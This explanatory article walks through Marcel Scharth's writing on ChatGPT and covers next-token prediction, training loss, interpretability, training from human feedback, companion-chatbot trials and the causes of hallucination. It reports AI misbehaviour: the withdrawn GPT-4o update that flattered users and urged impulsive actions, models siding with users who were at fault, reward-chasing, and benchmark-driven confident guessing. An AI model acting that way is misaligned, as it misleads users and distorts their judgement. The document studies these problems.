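# Marcel Scharth's explanations of how large language models work and where they fail

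## Scharth's articles and how a language model predicts text

Marcel Scharth lectures in business analytics at the University of Sydney. Between December 2022 and May 2024 he wrote three articles about OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the general public. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to generate text by predicting it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Scharth's background is in statistics and econometrics, the statistics of economic data. According to his University of Sydney Business School staff profile, *Marcel Scharth*, he received his PhD from VU University Amsterdam and the Tinbergen Institute in 2012, and his research interests include Bayesian methods, time series and causal inference.

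The first article, Scharth's *The ChatGPT chatbot is blowing people away with its writing skills* (2022), appeared in December 2022, the week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Scharth had tried the chatbot on exam questions he sets his own students, including some that required programming, and it had answered them correctly. His main claim is that much of ChatGPT's lead over earlier chatbots probably comes from OpenAI's training method, which used example conversations and feedback from people. He also discussed the chatbot that week on Radio Adelaide's breakfast programme, and the station posted the discussion as *The new chatbot in town* (2022).

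Scharth responded to OpenAI's launch of GPT-4 in March 2023 with *Evolution not revolution* (2023). GPT-4 scored among the top 10% in a simulated US bar exam, where its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. Scharth nonetheless judged it to be essentially a larger GPT-3.5 with safety improvements, and "not a new paradigm in AI research". The third article, *ChatGPT is now better than ever at faking human emotion and behaviour* (2024), followed the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. That model could hold spoken conversations in near real time, and in OpenAI's demonstrations it joked, giggled and flirted. Scharth warned that users could form deep attachments to such systems, which could lead to over-reliance, manipulation and even harm.

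Only the 2022 article explains how a model learns from text. Scharth writes that OpenAI's algorithms process books, news articles, Wikipedia pages and millions of websites, and that the models learn the patterns and structure of language from them. He also claims that ChatGPT can form a sophisticated, abstract "representation of the knowledge" in those texts, which in his view is why its answers are relevant as well as grammatical. The 2023 article briefly defines a large language model as a neural network trained on massive amounts of data "to understand and generate text".

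Neither article describes what the algorithms do with a page once they have it. The 2022 article hints at the answer when it mentions that OpenAI designed GPT-3, ChatGPT's forerunner, to continue a text prompt. Such a model also learns by continuing text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it works through many documents, predicting each next piece of text from what came before, and the training process corrects its parameters based on what actually came next.

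### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and Bristol Training's *What are LLMs?* cites OpenAI's rule of thumb that one token is about four characters of ordinary English. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare name may split into several. GPT-3 reads and writes every text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000.

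A language model must turn text into numbers before it can predict anything. It holds a long row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary and replaces each token in the prompt with the matching row. These rows then pass through a stack of layers. Southampton RSG Training's *Large Language Models* notes that nearly all of today's major models use a design called the transformer, whose central part is the attention mechanism. Attention lets the calculation at one position in the text use information from the positions before it. In the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the last word gives almost no hint of what follows, but by the final layer the numbers at its position can carry information from both "capital" and "Australia".

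From those numbers the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, then

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ᵥ)],

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. Every token receives a probability above zero, and together they add up to 1. This is next-token prediction: the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far.

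In an invented example, a model completing "The capital of Australia is" gives Canberra a probability of 0.62 and Sydney 0.30, and spreads the remaining 0.08 over all other tokens. (For simplicity, each city name counts as one token.) The model outputs only these probabilities. The software around it usually picks a word by sampling, which means drawing one token at random, with each token's chance equal to its probability. Over a hundred runs, it would pick Canberra about 62 times, Sydney about 30 times, and something else about eight times, perhaps "home", as in "home to the national parliament". Nearly a third of the runs would therefore name the wrong city, even though the model gives the right one the highest probability.

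Developers can make the most likely token even more likely by lowering a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1 again. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling, so Canberra rises to about 0.81 and Sydney falls to about 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, Canberra's probability approaches 1. Always choosing the top token suits a question with one answer, but it tends to make longer, freer writing flat and repetitive, so developers usually keep some randomness.

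The software then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It repeats this until the model produces a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. This basic procedure never revises an earlier token. If the software drew Sydney, the model computes its next probabilities from a sentence that already contains Sydney, and a fluent remark about the harbour becomes a likely continuation. A hallucination, which is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, can begin this way.

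After pretraining alone, a model only continues text in this way. Given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", it may write an answer or another quiz question, since documents that contain one quiz question often contain more. OpenAI turned such a text predictor into a conversational assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change its behavior.

### The training loss

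The same probabilities allow a calculation of how likely the model finds a whole passage. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is the product of the next-token probabilities:

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *P*(*x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

The upright bar means "given". If the model assigns a probability of 0.62 to "Canberra" and then 0.90 to a full stop after it, the probability that it continues the prompt with exactly "Canberra." is 0.62 × 0.90, or about 0.56. Because these probabilities are multiplied, even an excellent model assigns a tiny probability to a page of several hundred tokens. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

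Training needs a single number for how badly a prediction went, and that number is the loss. For a text of *n* tokens it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

*L* = −(1/*n*) × [log *P*(*x*₁) + log *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log *P*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)].

The lower the probability the model gave a token, the more that token adds to the sum, and a token given a probability of 1 adds nothing. The following example uses natural logarithms for the one position after "The capital of Australia is".

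| Next token in the document | Probability the model gave it | Loss at this position |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Any other token | at most 0.08 | at least 2.53 |

If the next token in the document is "Canberra", the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.48. The model gave the full stop after it a probability of 0.90, so the loss there is 0.11, and the average over the two tokens is 0.29. If the model had given "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, the loss on that token would have been 0.05.

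Training uses calculus to derive the correction from the loss. For each token, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score equals the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if it is the token that came next. Canberra's slope is 0.62 − 1 = −0.38 and Sydney's is +0.30. Training moves against the slope, so the update pushes Canberra's score up and the scores of Sydney and every other token down, each in proportion to its slope. Backpropagation carries the error backward through the layers to calculate how much each of the model's parameters contributed, and every parameter then shifts by a small step. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Pretraining repeats the cycle over hundreds of billions of words, according to Bristol Training.

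The loss measures only how well the prediction matches the document. When a web page wrongly names Sydney as the capital, the loss is 1.20 and the update raises the probability of Sydney. If 95 of every hundred pages with this opening continued with Canberra and five with Sydney, the model would minimize its average loss by giving them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Scharth ends his 2022 article by observing that AI systems "remain a reflection of their training data", which is close to literally true of this stage of training.

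### Facts and surface patterns

Learning to predict words can teach a model facts about Australia. After "The capital of Australia is", grammar narrows the choice very little, because any city name would fit. Knowing which names often appear near "Australia" doesn't help much either, since that probably favours Sydney, the larger and more famous city. To reduce its loss at this position, the model needs something that works like the fact itself, a link between Australia, the idea of a capital and Canberra.

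A model could store that one sentence word for word, and large models do memorise some passages that recur in their training text. But memorisation isn't enough for the whole task, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, and most long passages a model processes are new to it. It predicts better if what it has learned about Canberra also helps it complete "the Australian parliament sits in" and answer a quiz question in French. Arithmetic is a clearer example. Few documents contain the string "247 + 385 =", and a model that can add will predict the next token better than one that has only memorised sums. Bristol Training says that next-word prediction "forces" a model to develop internal representations of knowledge. That is a little too strong, because training rewards anything that lowers the loss, including a shallow cue that is usually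 right.

Critics of the technology emphasize those shallow cues. Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington who works on natural language processing, defines a language model in getAbstract's *If It Sounds Like Sci-Fi, It Probably Is* as "a system for modeling the distribution of words in text". A practitioner interviewed in Real World Data Science's *Why large language models should come with a content warning* (2022), a week before ChatGPT came out, predicted that such models would be "forever limited by the pattern recognition approach that they use". Bender's definition is correct and largely matches the formulas above, but it doesn't specify how the network arrives at the distribution, which is what the disagreement is about. The network might match phrases against phrases it has seen, or it might form internal states that represent things such as countries and capitals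 and compute with them.

It has become hard to argue that the newest systems only copy existing text. In May 2026 a reasoning model from OpenAI (a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers) solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, and no existing text could have contained the solution. Yet Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), which recounts that result, still calls the science of what such models are doing "far from settled". More than one kind of process can produce good answers, so some researchers study how a model reaches them.

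This field is called interpretability, and one of its most detailed studies includes work on capital cities. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Single units in a neural network tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations using units called "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers could then trace which features influenced which others in producing the output for a given prompt.

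In one example, the researchers gave the model a prompt to complete with the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce Austin. The prompt never mentions Texas. To check that the intermediate step mattered, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put California's in their place. The model then answered Sacramento, and with Georgia's features it answered Atlanta.

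This is hard to reconcile with the view that models only reproduce surface patterns. If the model had merely linked "Dallas" to "Austin", swapping one state for another mid-calculation should not have produced the matching capital. But the trace also contained a weaker path from Dallas to Austin that didn't pass through Texas. The model was using both a fact about geography and a plain word association for the same answer.

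In a second experiment, the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and the line it then wrote led up to that word. So a model that produces one token at a time can still prepare for a token several steps ahead.

These findings are limited because the imitation network captures only part of what the original computes, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The couplet and the Dallas prompt belong to that quarter. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been fine-tuned, so the study cannot show how much of this structure came from pretraining alone. Still, in the Dallas case, Scharth's phrase about an abstract representation of knowledge describes something that researchers found inside a model and altered, which changed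 the model's answer as predicted.

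## How human feedback turns a text predictor into a chatbot

Scharth credits much of ChatGPT's lead to OpenAI's use of human feedback in training, which fine-tunes the model using people's example answers and their judgments of which answers are better. In the 2022 article, he writes that the example conversations demonstrated the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and that feedback steered the model towards giving helpful answers and rejecting inappropriate requests. He thought the refusals were a big step for safety, since text generators can otherwise produce stereotypes, propaganda and false reviews. But he reported that users had already found ways around the safeguards, and that ChatGPT often wrote fake content when asked.

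OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT broadly supports this account. OpenAI (2022) said that each trainer wrote both the user's and the assistant's side of example conversations, and that trainers also ranked alternative answers by quality. The company used the same methods as for InstructGPT, a set of models it had built earlier that year, but collected the data slightly differently. Scharth also mentions InstructGPT, and calls ChatGPT the first popular model trained this way.

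### Example answers, rankings and rewards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors, who wrote and judged answers. These contractors, or labellers, first wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. The model still learned by next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but in the new examples an answer always follows a question, so the model becomes much less likely to continue a quiz question with another quiz question.

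Examples show a model what a good answer looks like, but they don't show it which of its own answers are poor. To provide that information, the labellers ranked four to nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a separate neural network with 6 billion parameters that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward.

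If the labeller preferred answer *w* to answer *l*, and the reward model gives them rewards *r*(*w*) and *r*(*l*), the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)), where σ(*d*) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*d*)].

The function σ, which is the softmax formula for two options, turns the gap between the two rewards into a probability that the labeller prefers *w*. If the reward model gives one answer 1.5 and another 0.5, the gap is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chose the other answer, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the update pushes the two rewards much harder, in the opposite direction. With a gap of 3, the predicted preference is 95%. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it. The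 researchers set the zero point so that the labellers' own example answers had an average reward of 0.

The reward model makes it possible to train the language model on far more answers than 40 people could read. In the last stage, the language model writes an answer to a customer's prompt and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of from examples to copy.

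A reward model only approximates what people like, and a language model that chases its scores too far will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model they had fine-tuned on the example answers. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the quantity to maximise is

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × log [*P*_new(*y* | *x*) / *P*_start(*y* | *x*)],

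where β sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented case with β at 0.1, a gushing answer earns a reward of 1.5, but the new model is 100 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty is 0.46 and the answer nets 1.04. A plain answer that earns 1.2, and that both models are equally likely to write, pays no penalty and comes out ahead.

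Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of that loss by mixing pretraining text into the last stage of training.

### What the labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

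The smaller model didn't necessarily know more just because people preferred its answers. On a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. GPT-3 had learned a great deal in pretraining that it didn't reliably apply to users' requests, and fine-tuning changed how it used that knowledge. This fits Scharth's explanation well, but it doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's success came from feedback, because ChatGPT also started from a newer model than GPT-3 and OpenAI offered it free in a simple chat window.

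The labellers were a small group, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so the model had learned more than its own trainers' tastes. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged like this partly because they had told labellers to reward humility. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's long-windedness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

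Human feedback doesn't by itself make a model refuse requests, because refusals also depend on the instructions given to labellers. For the InstructGPT training data, researchers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. The resulting models followed most instructions, including harmful ones, and when told to be toxic they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. For ChatGPT, OpenAI separately tried to train the model to refuse harmful requests and added an automatic filter to warn about or block some unsafe content, but acknowledged that the model would still sometimes comply.

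Developers have since changed almost every part of this recipe. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists several methods that need no separate reward model. One of them, direct preference optimization, applies a pairwise loss like the one above to the language model itself. Another needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, not a ranking. By 2025 OpenAI was taking its example answers from existing models as well as from people, and combining many reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Developers also train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the reward doesn't depend on human preferences.

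### User ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's interface let users rate answers and report harmful ones. Scharth wrote that the more feedback users gave, the more likely ChatGPT would be to decline requests that lead to undesirable output. This prediction may not hold, because users don't necessarily judge answers as OpenAI's trainers do. Trainers work from written guidelines, while someone who asks for a fake review will probably be pleased to get one and annoyed by a refusal.

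In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' ratings a more direct role in training an update to GPT-4o. The updated model, fully released on 25 April, was strikingly sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, OpenAI said that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The problem was clear to the company by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

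The update had introduced a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI found such ratings generally useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable answers, and the company's early assessment was that the new signal helped weaken its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Changes to the chatbot's memory and the freshness of its data may also have contributed, although each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own.

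Users' approval misled OpenAI a second time when it decided to release the update. The company had tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' response. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

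This episode is strong evidence against the idea that more user feedback reliably brings better judgment about when to say no. It isn't a clean test of Scharth's prediction, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account gives no figures for refusals of harmful requests. User feedback also helped end the episode, as it was among the signals staff monitored over the weekend before they withdrew the update. People can read a complaint and work out what is wrong, but a training algorithm only makes well-rated answers more common.

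Experiments confirm that people rate flattering answers highly even when the advice is bad. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, randomly assigning each person a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version. People who talked to the sycophantic version became about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Because the assignment was random, the difference in ratings is an effect of the sycophancy and not of who chose which chatbot.

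The problem extended beyond one update of one product. In their March 2026 *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper's preprint also used posts from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who is at fault in a dispute. In 2,000 cases where the forum had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

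### A friendly manner and its effects

The withdrawn update was to GPT-4o, the model Scharth had written about a year earlier. In that 2024 article, he notes that people are more likely to trust and cooperate with chatbots that show personality and social intelligence, which could be useful in education. He also warns of attachment, over-reliance and manipulation, partly because GPT-4o appeared designed to increase engagement, while no one had explicitly designed current systems to meet people's psychological needs.

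In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested some of this on GPT-4o. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot form and conversation type. The chatbot used text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging voice with more expressive intonation and content. Participants talked about whatever they liked, about a set personal topic such as what they were most grateful for, or about a set impersonal topic such as how historical events shaped technology.

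Participants spent the most time with the engaging voice, averaging 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Its other effects did not fit Scharth's warning. The table gives differences in scores after four weeks, adjusted for each person's starting score, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot. A minus sign means less loneliness, less emotional dependence on the chatbot or less compulsive use.

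| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More daily time with the chatbot | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

All of these are small on scales that run to four or five points. Voice users did slightly better than text users, though the advantage faded among people who used the chatbot longest each day. The voices also kept people talking longer, so adjusting for time leaves out any effect that a voice has by increasing use.

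The last row of the table most resembles Scharth's warning, but it is only a correlation. Heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more. Adjusting for how lonely they were at the start can't rule out the second explanation. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group, but every participant used a chatbot, so the drop could have come from the time of year.

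Surveys show how common these relationships have become but leave the same question open. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young people who use AI companions also have human friends. Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have social interactions with language models, according to a survey by Elon University's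 Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026).

To learn whether a friendly manner causes attachment, researchers have to vary the manner and keep everything else the same. The OpenAI and MIT trial did not fully do this, because its text condition was ordinary ChatGPT, which was already warm. An automatic classifier found empathy in 47% of the text chatbot's messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one.

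In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made Meta's open model Llama 3.1 more or less "relationship-seeking" by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal calculations. At the high end the model joked, expressed emotions and claimed experiences of its own, and at the low end it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with the model at one of five strengths for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

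The warmer versions caused more attachment. On scales from 0 to 100, people who talked to them reported feeling about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 10 points better understood than people who talked to the colder ones. Their intention to seek AI companionship in future was about 6 points higher. These effects were strongest at a moderate level of warmth, and Kirk and colleagues calculate that typical models released in 2025 were already close to that level. At the highest setting, people liked the chatbot less.

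After a month, relationship-seeking had made no detectable difference to people's anxiety, depression, loneliness or general wellbeing. People found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points in the first session but only 4 in the twentieth, even as their sadness at parting grew. The researchers estimate that giving 23 people a warmer version instead of a colder one led one additional person to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less. A company that trains on ratings of single answers will miss this, because it measures people's reactions when warmth appeals to them most.

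Scharth was therefore right that simulated emotion can create attachment, but the trials did not find the harm he feared, on average, within a month. Neither trial rules out harm to unusually vulnerable people or over several years. Manipulation is harder to judge because neither trial tested a chatbot designed to get something from its users. The conflict experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that a chatbot can shift people's judgment of their own conduct in a single conversation, even without a friendly personality. In a companion experiment, 804 people read written answers, and flattery affected them whether the style was humanlike or machine-like.

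## Why chatbots state falsehoods and whether they can signal doubt

Chatbots also mislead people by getting facts wrong, a problem Scharth raises in two articles. In 2022, he wrote that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers for inaccuracy. He also called the chatbot's knowledge "static" because it could not look up new information. In March 2023, he repeated OpenAI's warning that GPT-4 still made up false information, although the company's results suggested it was more reliable than earlier models. He hardly explains the cause in either article and leaves open whether more data and computing power would fix the problem.

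Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, have since offered an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that pretraining makes such errors likely, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing.

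### Facts without a pattern

A model can learn spelling rules from some words and apply them to others, but it can't work out a birthday it has never read, because birthdays follow no rule. It has, however, read thousands of sentences in which a date follows the words "was born on".

To show that errors follow, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this test if it "accepts" every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible falsehoods. The share of the model's own output that is false then satisfies

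error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the training text that the model accepts and the share of its own output that it accepts. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss simply by rescaling its probabilities.

The proof considers the two ways a model can fail the test. One is to accept a falsehood. The model gives each falsehood it accepts a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it writes that falsehood more often than a random pick from the list would produce it. The other is to reject a true statement. Suppose the model rejects 20% of the training text. If δ is zero, 20% of its own output must also be statements it rejects. True statements can make up only a little of that 20%, because each has a probability of at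 most 1/|*E*| and there are far fewer truths than falsehoods, so the rest must be false. The factor of 2 appears because truths and falsehoods each make up only half of the test.

A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.5%. If a model with a δ of zero got 15% of the test wrong, at least 29% of its answers about birthdays would be false.

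The error rate therefore depends on how many facts the model has had no chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, though not necessarily the ones that appear once. The method goes back to Alan Turing and also works for animals. If a fifth of the animals a naturalist has recorded are the only ones of their species so far, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is also about a fifth. The full theorem subtracts some terms that shrink as the training text grows, so with 100 million birthday statements and a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum in this example is about 18%.

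The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that the right answers are random and unrelated to each other. It also assumes that users ask about each person as often as the training text does. Real text and real users satisfy none of these conditions exactly. Errors in the text or extra ways of phrasing a fact would probably raise the error rate, as the researchers note, while any pattern that helps a model guess would lower it. The proof does not require the model to write one token at a time, so falsehoods can also arise without an unlucky draw like "Sydney".

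Some false answers have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, although the word was in the question. A model processes such a word as a few tokens rather than as letters. A related reasoning model spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models also repeat errors that are common in their training text.

*Innovation* (2026), a mathematical paper on hallucination, identifies a weakness in Kalai and Santosh Vempala's earlier theory, from 2024. In that theory, the training documents are the only standard of truth. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version largely avoids this problem because it lets "error" mean any set of plausible falsehoods, but it still assumes that every training document is correct.

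Kalai and colleagues dispute other writers' claim that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that this holds only for pretrained models that match their training text well. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. This refutes the strict claim, but such a program would make a poor general assistant. They also cite theoretical work in which any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Developers can therefore reduce false answers by accepting more refusals, but must judge how many refusals users will tolerate.

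### Tests that reward guessing

Fine-tuning could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give it partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

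Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs nothing, guessing gains 0.3 points on average and abstaining gains 0. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, guessing yields 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should abstain. In general, with confidence *p* and a penalty of *k* points, guessing pays when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *k* > 0, or *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

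Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 75% confidence. (They print this penalty as 2, but their formula gives 3.) The results could then show whether a model adjusts how readily it answers as the threshold changes.

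OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of this table apply the penalties above to OpenAI's percentages.

| Result per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No specific answer | 1 | 52 |
| Score if errors cost 1 point | −51 | −4 |
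| Score if errors cost 3 points | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy than the newer model but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model still got more questions wrong than right, so it was still guessing, but its results show that a developer can cut errors sharply while losing little accuracy.

This doesn't show how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. OpenAI acknowledges that tests do not directly cause hallucinations, and the argument is more about developers' incentives than any measured effect on training. Human feedback can also have the opposite effect and teach models to hedge, as it seems to have done with InstructGPT.

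*Nature* published a version of the work in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. According to its abstract, hallucinations persist in even the best models. The website Live in the Future gives a rough estimate that GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, produces about 1.5 confident wrong answers for every right one, and that Anthropic's Claude produces about 0.6. If the first ratio is correct, GPT-5.5 answered at most 40% of the questions correctly, so they must have been hard. Error rates in everyday use are probably much lower, and they vary with the subject, whether the model can search the web and how readily it declines to answer.

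### What a confidence indicator would measure

Scharth suggested in 2022 that a "confidence indicator" could be built on top of ChatGPT. It would show the model's confidence in its information and leave users to decide whether to rely on it. He noted that some question-answering systems already had one.

Such an indicator is only useful if it is well calibrated, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers marked 80%, about 80% should be correct. A model can be well calibrated without knowing the answers. If it guesses at random on true-or-false questions and always reports 50% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose an answer.

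Pretraining encourages calibration, because a model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Training on human feedback doesn't. If one answer pleases labellers 70% of the time and another 30%, a model earns the most reward by always giving the first, so training pushes its probability for that answer towards 1. The penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this change but doesn't remove the incentive.

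OpenAI saw this effect in GPT-4 in 2023. In its charts for multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was under 1 percentage point after pretraining and about 7 after reinforcement learning. GPT-4's confidence still matched its accuracy far better than GPT-3.5's did in an early study of medical exam questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

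Multiple-choice questions make confidence easy to measure because each option is a single letter. In free text, a model splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer. In the capital-city example, some of the probability went to "home", which could begin an equally true sentence. To measure confidence in free text, researchers can ask a model the same question many times, group the answers by meaning, and treat the share in the largest group as its confidence.

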